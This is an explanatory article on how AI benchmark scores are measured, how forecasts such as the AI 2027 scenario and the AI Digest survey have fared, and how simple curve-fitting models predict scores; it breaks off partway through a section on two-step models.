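# How well simple models and the AI 2027 scenario have predicted AI benchmark results

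## What is being forecast, and who makes the forecasts

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, independent testers publish their own, and forecasters try to predict them. Some forecasters fit a curve to past results, others ask a panel, and a few write scenarios with dates and numbers. A prominent scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), which describes the arrival of superhuman AI. A forecast of a benchmark score can be proved wrong within a year, much sooner than most forecasts about AI, which stay open for many years.

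### How a score comes about

One example of a benchmark is SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well AI systems repair software. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each of its 500 tasks comes from a real issue (a bug report or a request for a change) in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives the issue's text and the project's code, and edits the code. A program then runs tests that the system never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and must still pass after the edit, which catches repairs that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of tasks solved.

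The score measures a model together with the software around it. The 500 tasks are a subset of an older and larger benchmark, SWE-bench. OpenAI pointed out that on SWE-bench Lite, a separate subset chosen to be easier, GPT-4 scored anywhere from 2.7% to 28.3% depending on the tools and instructions its users gave it. The effort put into prompts, tools and computing time to get a system's best performance is usually called elicitation. Independent testers have to make such choices too. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, lists some of its choices on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. It runs 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines, blocks network access, and deletes the later history of each project so that a model cannot look up the fix a person wrote. When Epoch upgraded its tools, test environments and limits on text length in February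 2026 and reran key models, their scores rose significantly.

Forecasters mostly predict the best score, meaning the highest score that any AI system has reached on a benchmark by a given date. This score stays the same for months, jumps when somebody releases a stronger model or better tools, and falls only if someone finds a fault in the run that set it.

### The other tests

Cybench consists of 40 challenges from four capture-the-flag contests, in which competitors find and exploit weaknesses in computer programs. The score is the share of challenges a system solves. OSWorld consists of 361 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. Its maintainers keep revising it. In an analysis of a forecasting survey, Epoch AI warned that a July 2025 update changed most of the tasks, so scores from before and after it are not easily comparable.

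FrontierMath is a set of original math problems written by expert mathematicians. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours. The AI system submits a short program that returns the answer, and a computer checks the answer. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a second version in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems. This version has 338 problems, including 43 in an extra-hard group called Tier 4. A 2025 forecast about FrontierMath therefore refers to a somewhat different test from the current one.

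METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, created RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research, such as making a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip. Each problem has its own measure of performance, so METR rescales the results to make 0 the performance of the starting code and 1 a level set by human experts. A system's overall score is its average across the seven problems. Scores can exceed 1, and Epoch AI put the theoretical maximum at about 1.82.

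METR also publishes time horizons for AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the system works on it. For example, a system with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR estimates the time horizon from the system's successes and failures on tasks of many lengths.

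### Saturation

A benchmark with a maximum score eventually becomes saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the maximum score. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, from which a benchmark can recover when a new kind of model arrives.

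They measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap, which is roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. They then convert this ratio, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which runs from 0 to 1. Of the 60 language benchmarks they examined, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, their threshold for high saturation.

That count of 29 depends on how Akhtar and colleagues compute the standard error. They treat a test with n tasks as if it had only √n, so that very large benchmarks do not dominate. For a 500-task benchmark on which the best model scores 80% and the fifth-best 76%, the index is 0.90 with √500 (about 22) tasks and 0.10 with all 500. The two methods rank benchmarks in nearly the same order (the rank correlation is 0.92), but fewer than one benchmark in five stays in the same band of the index. The index also treats the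 highest score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot by itself distinguish saturation from stagnation. Their evidence that some benchmarks are more saturated than others is much stronger than their evidence for the figure of 29.

Finding the true ceiling is hard even for a well-studied test. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% between August 2025 and February 2026, and OpenAI investigated why. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that an earlier model had failed to solve consistently. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. Faulty tasks don't set a hard limit either, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data. GPT-5.2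 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Anyone who fits a curve that levels off at a ceiling has to choose a value for it, and informed estimates differ by several percentage points.

Near the ceiling, a score can also hide large differences in ability. According to Epoch AI, Claude Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws, but in the spring of 2026 scores were close to the maximum on many of the tests that people first used to compare the two models' cybersecurity skills. The gap became clear only on newer, harder tests. On Cybench, Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic ran, ten times out of ten, and the company judged the benchmark no longer informative enough about leading models. The results table in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a page for a later model, includes neither Cybench nor SWE-bench Verified. This complicates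 forecasting, because the best score on a benchmark may stop rising simply because the leading companies have stopped running it.

### Three kinds of forecaster

A simple model is a formula with a few parameters, such as a straight line or an S-shaped curve, that forecasters fit to past results and extend forward. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same data gets the same forecast, and can also run the formula on earlier years to see how well it would have predicted them. The formula uses only the scores, so the announcement of a much stronger AI model doesn't change the forecast until that model's results are in the data. A person still has to choose the curve, the starting date and the ceiling.

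Human forecasters can use whatever they know. In a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people forecast the best scores at the end of 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, OSWorld, FrontierMath and RE-Bench. They could also give a range and their reasons, some of which involved factors that trend lines leave out, such as whether a company would want to advertise a high score on a hacking test. The usual summary of such a panel is its median, the forecast with half the answers above it and half below. Epoch AI describes the respondents as fairly junior, with unusually high expectations of AI. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Digest found them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they are not a random sample of experts. Judging by their stated reasons, many of them also extended trend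 lines.

A scenario writer describes one possible future as a chain of events with dates and numbers. Each year's events depend on the previous year's, so the numbers are consistent with one another. This makes a scenario vivid and easy to argue with, but hard to grade, because one early error can make everything after it inaccurate.

AI 2027 is a scenario of this kind. Its five authors are Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger, who rewrote the text to make it readable; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Eli Lifland, who has a strong record in forecasting competitions; and Romeo Dean, then a computer science student at Harvard. They published it on 3 April 2025, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy. The story starts in mid-2025 and is divided into dated sections, which cover several months each at first and one month each for most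 of 2027. It then splits into two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time until they reached an end, then threw the draft away and did it again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people.

The scenario and the survey are not independent. Lifland co-founded AI Digest, and according to Epoch AI, the survey helps track something like the worldview of AI 2027. Agreement between the panel's and the scenario's forecasts of a score is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent forecasts.

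### Most likely year, median and distribution

A forecast that gives a single year for an event can mean several things. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded to produce the scenario, distinguishes two of them. The modal year is the year in which the event is most likely to happen, and the median is the date by which it has a 50% chance of having happened. Both summarise a probability distribution, which spreads 100% of the probability over all possible dates.

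Here is an invented distribution for some AI milestone, as a forecaster might have written it down in 2025:

| Year of arrival | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | 2032–35 | 2036–45 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 6% | 18% | 15% | 12% | 9% | 7% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| Running total | 6% | 24% | 39% | 51% | 60% | 67% | 80% | 91% | 100% |

The forecaster considers 2027 the most likely year for the milestone, but gives only a 24% chance that it will arrive by the end of that year. The median is 2029. The distribution is right-skewed, with a long tail of later years, because the milestone could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier. If 2027 ends without the milestone, the forecaster removes the first two columns and rescales the rest to 100%. This moves the median to 2031, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

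The year in AI 2027's title is Kokotajlo's modal forecast. His median was 2027 when the work began but had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that they kept the story's timeline because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that events would move faster than the story only about one time in five. On that reading, the authors expected the world to lag behind their story, so a lag is little evidence against them unless its size is also measured.

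The way a scenario is written can also make its dates earlier. For example, a plan might have ten steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of taking one month and a 20% chance of taking three. A writer who picks the most likely outcome at every step would have the plan finish in ten months. The median is 14 months, and the chance of finishing in ten is about 11%.

Around the start of 2026, several newspapers, including the Guardian, compared the old modal year of 2027 with median years from a new model and reported a delay. AI Futures Project objected that modes and medians measure different things. The forecasts had slipped, but the newspapers measured the slip from the wrong starting point. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches top human experts at nearly all mental work, moved from 2028 to December 2030,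 and Lifland's moved from 2031 to about January 2035. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points of a distribution instead of one median year. For the table above, those would be a 20% chance by the autumn of 2027 and an 80% chance by the end of 2035.

### Why the records matter

Nobody can yet check a forecast of AGI for 2030 or 2035, but the forecasters rely on benchmark results, which can be checked. In the same AI Futures Project post, Lifland describes how these results changed his own forecasts. In July 2022 he moved his AGI median from 2060 to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, MATH (competition mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). In December 2024 he moved it from 2035 to 2032, partly because RE-Bench scores were higher than he would have guessed. One of the two models that he and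 his colleagues published alongside AI 2027 extends the trend in time horizons to the point where AI can take over the work of programmers. If such trends had failed to predict scores one year ahead, there would be little reason to trust them five years ahead.

Accurate forecasts of scores support only part of the argument, which also depends on high scores leading to large events. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench problems have quick feedback and few things going on at once, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code. A system could therefore do very well on the benchmark and still be unable to automate the research. Much of the disagreement about dates concerns this step from scores to events. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who expects AGI to take decades, differs from Lifland largely in how much he thinks can be learned from benchmarks about progress towards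 AGI, so the two could agree on every score for the coming year and still disagree about when AGI will arrive.

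## Stating a forecast and deciding what counts as the result

Two honest people could disagree about whether the forecast "AI will score 85% on SWE-bench Verified in 2025" came true. They might disagree about whether to count a score from a system that had five attempts at each task, or a score that only the developer had measured. Forecasters can prevent most such disputes by writing rules in advance for the resolution, which is the ruling, by a stated source and date, on what the forecast quantity turned out to be. AI Digest wrote such rules for its survey about 2025. Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events, then copied several of the survey's questions, and its traders had good reason to look for gaps in the rules.

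### The version of the test

The survey's Cybench question counted only the 40 challenges of August 2024, because the benchmark's maintainers might swap in newer ones (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). The OSWorld question did not specify a version, and OSWorld changed halfway through 2025.

XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes the revised test, which replaced the old one under the same name. About ten people spent about two months fixing around 300 reported problems. Many came from live websites. Some sites had started to block automated visitors, and one had removed the export button that a task depended on. In other cases the answer key was too narrow. For example, it listed changing a code editor's background as impossible, although an extension can do it.

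One trader on Manifold's *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* compared systems scored on both versions of the benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 26–28% on the original to about 36% on the new version, while OpenAI's computer-use model fell from 36% to about 31%, so no fixed correction could convert old scores into new ones. Eli Lifland, who ruled on the survey's questions, first told traders that he would use the original version, estimate a score for it, or void the question. But the maintainers had stopped reporting scores on the original, and in the end the new version counted.

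Epoch AI found that the maintainers had edited another 10% or so of the instructions after July 2025, and that about 10% of tasks use live data from the internet.

### The systems that count

Epoch AI first reported that OSWorld's best score as of the end of 2025 was 66.3%, then corrected it to 72.6% after publication. The question covered any AI system, including several models working together. The higher score came from an agent that combined GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, according to Aigazine's *GPT-5 agent hits 72.6% success rate on OSWorld automation benchmark*. The leaderboard's default view left out such agents and showed only single models that work through the screen. At least one Manifold trader had overlooked this restriction, which may also explain Epoch's first figure.

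The correction of only 6.3 percentage points moved the answer from Manifold's 60–70% band to its 70–80% band. It also raised the best score from below the 72.4% that students had achieved on the original test to just above it.

Rules should also cover models that a company has announced but not released. For example, OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, before releasing it and while the survey was still open.

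### The help a system may have

Many disputes are about elicitation, especially the use of repeated attempts. Pass@k scoring counts a task as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a system solves a task with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a 30% chance on one attempt becomes 83% with five. This scoring method requires a person or program to pick out the successful attempt.

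The survey's organisers banned pass@k on SWE-bench Verified because a software engineer fixing a real bug can't see the hidden tests. They allowed it on RE-Bench, where METR had also computed best-of-several results for its human experts. The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2024 came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made 128 half-hour attempts at each problem, with the scoring program picking the best attempt.

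Some methods fall between one attempt and many. A trader on Manifold noticed the setting "N=10" on an OSWorld agent and checked whether it broke the ban. The trader decided it didn't, because the agent explored several courses of action but never consulted the grader.

The rules also limited an AI system's computing costs to what a person would be paid for the same work. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?*, which copies a question from the following year's survey, explains how to calculate the limit. Suppose a test has ten questions that would cost $10, $20 and so on up to $100 for people to solve, and an AI system solves six of them. The limit is the cost of the six cheapest questions, $210, plus $60 for each of the four unsolved questions, because the most expensive of those six costs $60. That makes $450. Companies often don't publish their costs,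 and the organisers marked o3's first FrontierMath score as unconfirmed for this reason.

A model's score also depends on the software used to run it. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that custom software raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 62.3% to 70.2%. DeepSeek reported 57.6% for one of its models, while Epoch AI got 33% with its own tools. A forecast of "the best score" has to state which of these scores would count.

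### The source of the score

A forecast needs a source for the starting value as well as for the result. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 55% when the survey opened on 30 November 2024. After OpenAI announced o3 with a score of 71.7%, the organisers updated the figure they showed respondents, so early and late respondents started from different numbers. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues wrote that the 71.7% did not count because o3 had made five attempts at each task. They gave the best valid score at the end of December as 62%.

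How accurate the forecast looks depends on the starting score. The panel's median forecast was 88%, and the best actual score was 80.9%. That is 78% of the predicted gain from a starting score of 55%, 73% from 62%, and 56% from 71.7%.

The organisers had also given 35% as the best Cybench score, unaware that the US government's AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1.

On FrontierMath, the starting value and the result came from different testers. OpenAI reported the starting value of about 24% for o3, and Epoch AI measured the final 40.7%, so the best score rose by about 17 points. But o3's highest score in Epoch's own tests was 18.7%, which makes the rise 22 points on Epoch's measurements alone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* complained of a larger gap between the two testers for one model, with 32% from OpenAI and 11% from Epoch.

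Testers may also leave out tasks. A trader on Manifold's market *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* pointed out that OpenAI was reporting scores on 477 of the 500 tasks. A score of 80% on those 477 would be between 76% and 81% on the full set, depending on how many of the other 23 the model solved.

Someone also has to rule on cases the rules don't settle. Lifland did this for the survey and also chose the scoring method. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, he stayed anonymous on the leaderboard for that reason. Anonymity reduces his conflict of interest but doesn't remove it, because he also co-wrote AI 2027 and several of his colleagues were competing. A judge with no forecast of their own would be better.

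### Dates and missing results

Testers often publish a score weeks after a model's release, so a single deadline can leave it unclear whether a model counts. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?* set two deadlines, 28 February for the model's release and 30 April for METR's report of its time horizon. The 2026 survey instead lets the judge include late evaluations of models released that year. This is more flexible, but forecasters can't know in advance whether a late evaluation will count.

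Vague dates cause similar trouble. AI 2027 forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified for "mid-2025", which leaves open whether a September score would count. A calendar date also needs a time zone. When AI Futures Project announced that the 2026 survey would close at the end of the day "anywhere on Earth", a reader asked which of two time zones, 24 hours apart, the phrase meant.

Sometimes nobody runs the full test. The RE-Bench question asked for the best average score on the original seven problems. The panel's median forecast was 1.1, and the reported result was 1.13, but that came from a run of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the problems. If Gemini 3 Pro had averaged less than about 1.03 on the other two, its seven-problem score would have been below the forecast. Epoch AI also noted that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher if anyone had tested them. The 1.13 is a reasonable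 estimate, but it isn't precise enough to establish whether the panel's forecast was slightly too high or slightly too low.

A formula can guarantee that a forecasting question gets an answer even if no new measurements are published. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* takes its answer from a line fitted to the models that set records in the 12 months before the latest record. A trader calculated that if METR published no more measurements after Claude Opus 4.6, the answer would be 3.7 months, based mostly on models from 2025.

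### How a test can fail before the deadline

A benchmark can keep producing scores after it stops measuring what people care about. SWE-bench Verified has three known weaknesses, which don't all bias scores in the same direction.

Some of its tests reject correct solutions. In one task, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. For Epoch's estimate that 5% to 10% of tasks are faulty, Brand and Denain examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, and judged 14 invalid. If the same rate held for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark would be faulty. Extending that rate to tasks that only one or two systems had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

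OpenAI's figure of 16% came from a different set of tasks, the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task. These repeated reviews and the larger sample make OpenAI's figure the better guide to the hard tasks. Neither team checked the tasks that most systems solve, so neither figure is an error rate for the whole benchmark.

Contamination, meaning that a model saw the tasks or answers in training, pushes scores up. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, for up to 15 turns, to see what they remembered. Each model could reproduce the human-written repair or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID. OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training, and stopped reporting scores. The experiment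 shows that models had seen some of the answers, but OpenAI did not estimate how many points this adds to a score.

The survey's rules let the organisers adjust or disqualify a score that contamination had substantially increased. OpenAI published its evidence of contamination on 23 February 2026, after the organisers had accepted a score of 80.9%. A rule like this needs a deadline for new evidence and a definition of "substantially".

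Code that passes the tests may also be rejected by a project's maintainers. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests (proposed code changes) and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already accepted, without knowing which were which. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests would not have been merged, and the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under the automatic grader. The maintainers rejected some changes for poor style and others because they broke other code or failed to fix the problem.

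METR does not consider this a fixed limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR also found weak signs that the gap was growing by about 10 points a year, but the effect was no longer statistically significant when METR included only record-setting models.

The reviewers also looked at 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task. This may not conflict with OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests are likely to be common. An unfair test can also reject a change that is wrong for another reason.

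A forecast of a benchmark score is correct if it matches the score, whether or not the score reflects how much real work the systems can do. For example, a forecast of 81% on SWE-bench Verified for the end of 2025 was correct, even if the systems could not do 81% of a maintainer's work.

### Revised and retired tests

FrontierMath had a larger revision than OSWorld. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. For the second version, released on 12 June, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. Scores rose and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's summary, *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

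For its index of general ability, Epoch AI still uses old scores for models without new ones, but rescales them. It estimates that 43% of the problems in the first version's main set and 40% of those in Tier 4 were faulty, so it treats 57% or 60% as a perfect score. On that scale, the survey's final 40.7% becomes about 70%. This is only an approximation, because the conversion assumes that systems failed every faulty problem. A forecast for late 2026 could miss by roughly the difference between the old and rescaled scores if its author fitted a curve to old scores and the judge used new ones.

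Switching to a replacement test may not help for long. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too, and OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. Meanwhile, the best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

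When a test changes, the forecaster should leave the original forecast unchanged and publish a separate one for the new version. If someone still runs the old version, the judge should use that score to resolve the original forecast. Otherwise, the judge can estimate a conversion from systems tested on both versions, as long as their scores changed by similar amounts. On OSWorld, some scores rose and others fell, so voiding the question would have been defensible.

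However, a record that leaves out void questions may omit the cases where progress was fastest, because people are more likely to abandon a test when scores rise quickly. Forecasters should list these questions with the last known score.

The choice between these options should also be made before the change. In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework it used to rate its models' dangers, and the following month the survey's organisers announced that two questions about those ratings would resolve as ambiguous. In the final results, the question on persuasion had no answer, but the one on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks resolved "yes".

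### A checklist for a gradeable forecast

The right-hand column fills in the checklist for an invented forecast about FrontierMath.

| Decide in advance | Example |
|---|---|
| Test and version | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, version 2, private problems only |
| Forecast | Median and 80% range for the highest score |
| Systems | Any model that the public can use by the release deadline |
| Help allowed | One submitted answer per problem, Epoch AI's standard tools and limits |
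| Source | Epoch AI's benchmark page, for both the starting value and the result |
| Judge | A named person who has made no forecast on the question |
| Dates | Model released by 31 December 2027; score published by 29 February 2028, 23:59 UTC |
| If nobody tests the newest models | The highest published score stands, with a note listing the untested models |
| If the test changes | Use version 2 scores if Epoch AI still publishes them; otherwise void the question and list it |
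| Late corrections | The judge accepts new evidence until 31 March 2028 |

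## Building a simple model of benchmark scores

A forecaster fits a simple model by adjusting a formula's parameters until its output matches past record scores as closely as possible. The formulas range from one with no parameters to one that covers dozens of benchmarks together.

They are easy to compare on an invented benchmark whose best score was 20% at month 0 and 50% at month 12. The forecaster wants to predict the best score at month 36.

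### No change

The persistence baseline is the forecast that the best score will stay where it is now, which here means 50% at month 36. The best score rarely goes down, so this forecast is nearly always too low. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have been 19 points too low for 2025, when the best valid score rose from 62% to 80.9%. Forecasters compare other formulas with this baseline because a formula is worth using only if it is more accurate.

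Persistence is much more accurate when scores don't steadily rise or fall. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on questions from 12 dated collections, covering subjects from biomedicine to patents. They used each model's accuracy on earlier questions to forecast its accuracy on the next period's questions. They also used published results from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark that keeps adding new problems. The table shows the average error in percentage points.

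| Method | Next year | Next month | Next month, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all past periods | 3.1 | 2.2 | 15.5 |
| Straight line | 2.8 | 1.5 | 8.5 |
| ARIMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 10.3 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.1 | 1.4 | 9.1 |
| Persistence | 2.0 | 1.7 | 8.5 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 8.8 |

ARIMA is a standard statistical method that forecasts from recent values and recent forecast errors. Exponential smoothing averages all past values but gives the newest ones the most weight. Chronos-2 is a neural network pretrained on many other time series.

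For yearly forecasts, persistence had about a third less error than the historical average. Only Chronos-2 beat persistence, by less than a tenth of a point. For monthly scores, which are noisier, every method except the historical average beat persistence. No method beat persistence on LiveCodeBench.

These results suggest that elaborate methods add little when the series is short and noisy, as a list of record scores usually is. They don't show that persistence forecasts a best score well, because Thomas and colleagues tested the same models on newer and newer questions, while a best score rises when better models take the same test.

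### A straight line

A straight line has two parameters, a slope m and a starting value c:

score = m × t + c

The invented scores rose by 30 points in 12 months, so the slope m is 2.5 points a month. The forecast is 80% at month 24 and an impossible 110% at month 36. A forecaster could cap the line at 100%, but faulty tasks make a perfect score unlikely.

### An S-curve

The usual remedy is to draw the straight line on a different scale. A score of 20% means one success for every four failures, so the odds, p/(1 − p), are 0.25. Odds can grow without limit, and their logarithm, the log-odds, has no lower limit either. A straight line in log-odds turns into an S-curve when the forecaster converts it back to percentages:

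score = σ(at + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Between month 0 and month 12, the odds on the invented benchmark rose from 0.25 to 1. If they continue to quadruple every year, they will be 4 at month 24 (a score of 80%) and 16 at month 36 (94%). In the formula, a is 0.1155 per month and b is −1.386.

| Month | Persistence | Straight line | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 36 | 50% | 110% | 94% |
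| 48 | 50% | 140% | 98% |

The straight line and the S-curve predict the same score at month 24. A one-year forecast from a middling score therefore depends little on which of them the forecaster chose, and its success is weak evidence for either.

Differences in task difficulty are another reason to expect an S-curve. Suppose a benchmark has a few very easy tasks, a few very hard ones and many in between, and that AI systems improve at a steady rate. The score rises slowly while systems master the easy tasks, quickly through the middle, and slowly again at the end. If the difficulties follow a bell curve, the score over time follows the bell curve's running total, which has nearly the same shape as σ.

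Log-odds can also help compare an easier test with a harder one. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared six systems' scores on the exam benchmark MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a gap of 1 between two systems on MMLU became about 0.98 on MMLU-Pro, so the harder test lowered all the scores by roughly the same amount. In percentage points, a gap of 1 became 1.31. But with only six systems, Costa could not reliably detect a difference between the gaps on the two tests if it was smaller than about 25%.

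The log-odds scale works poorly at low scores. On a test with 100 tasks, solving two instead of one raises the log-odds by 0.70. At the invented benchmark's rate, that one extra task would count as six months of progress. A score of zero has no log-odds. An S-curve is therefore a poor guide to a new, very hard benchmark until systems can solve a fair share of its tasks.

### The ceiling

The formula above assumes that scores can reach 100%. To allow for a lower ceiling, L, a forecaster can multiply the curve by it:

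score = L × σ(at + b)

The two invented scores can't determine the ceiling, L, as well as the other two parameters, because a curve with any ceiling above 50% can pass exactly through both scores. The forecast for month 36 is 94% with a ceiling of 100%, 86% with a ceiling of 90%, and 78% with a ceiling of 80%.

A third score would make it possible to fit the ceiling, but the estimate would be unreliable. If the score at month 24 is 80%, the fitted ceiling is 100%. If it is 76%, the ceiling drops to 90%, and if it is 84%, the ceiling rises to an impossible 112%. Differences in elicitation can easily change a score by four points.

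The same problem occurs with real data. In one forum discussion, a participant fitted S-curves with free ceilings to the scores on four leaderboards to estimate what share of the tasks was unsolvable. All the curves levelled off below 80%. The participant thought it implausible that more than 20% of the tasks were faulty, and considered slowing progress a better explanation. The fit alone can't show which explanation is right, because a low ceiling and a slowdown both make scores flatten early. For comparison, audits of SWE-bench Verified have put the share of faulty tasks between 5% and 16%.

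*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted three formulas to the record scores on five benchmarks, with seven to ten records for each benchmark: a straight line, an S-curve whose ceiling is estimated from the data, and a Gompertz curve, which is a lopsided S that approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves its floor. Krakauer chose among them using AIC, a statistic that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each extra parameter.

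The S-curve fit best on MMLU, with a ceiling of 94%, and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with a ceiling of 92%. The Gompertz curve fit best on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, with a ceiling of 104%. The straight line fit best on both mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. On MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K, the AIC values of the line and the better curve differed by at most 2.3, which is small for so few data points. On MATH, the line fit clearly better than the curves, even though scores cannot rise past 100%. A close fit to past scores is therefore not enough reason to choose a formula for predicting future ones.

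It is safer to fix the ceiling in advance, using an audit of the tasks if one exists, and to publish the forecast for two or three plausible ceilings. If a benchmark has no natural maximum, forecasters have to use judgement to set the ceiling anyway. For RE-Bench, one team of forecasters set it at 1.67, below Epoch AI's figure of 1.82.

### Training compute instead of time

Early models of benchmark scores often used training compute instead of time as the horizontal axis. Training compute is the number of calculations that go into training an AI model. Companies plan their compute in advance, and more of it tends to produce better AI models.

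David Owen of Epoch AI tested this approach in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), using data on 11 model designs in 36 sizes, whose training compute differed by a factor of up to about 100,000. Two models trained with equal compute can perform differently, because one may be too large for the amount of text it learned from. Owen therefore converted each model's size and training data into the compute that an ideally balanced model would have needed to predict text equally well. He fitted an S-curve to the smaller models' benchmark scores and checked it against the larger models' scores.

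When Owen extrapolated to ten times more compute, his average error was 6 percentage points for overall scores on collections of tasks. Single tasks were much harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them, but far larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and these jumps partly cancel out in an average over many tasks. Owen also found that steep rises are hard to predict from low-scoring models alone. S-curves over time have the same weakness when scores are near zero.

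Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used far more data than earlier work, with results from about 7,000 versions of models on six benchmarks. For each level of compute, they estimated an upper limit that only a small, chosen share of models should exceed, rather than a typical score. They fitted these limits to earlier models and tested them on later ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models under the limit was within 2 percentage points of the intended share. In mathematical reasoning, the limit kept rising, so later models did better than earlier ones had with the same compute.

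The main obstacle to using training compute as a predictor for the strongest models is that companies keep it secret, whereas release dates are always public. In a sample of 62 systems, Costa found no estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026.

### Two-step models

A two-step model first forecasts a capability score, one number for a system's general ability, and then converts it into a benchmark score. The first step is a straight line in time and the second is an S-curve:

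capability = ct + d

score = σ(e × capability + f)

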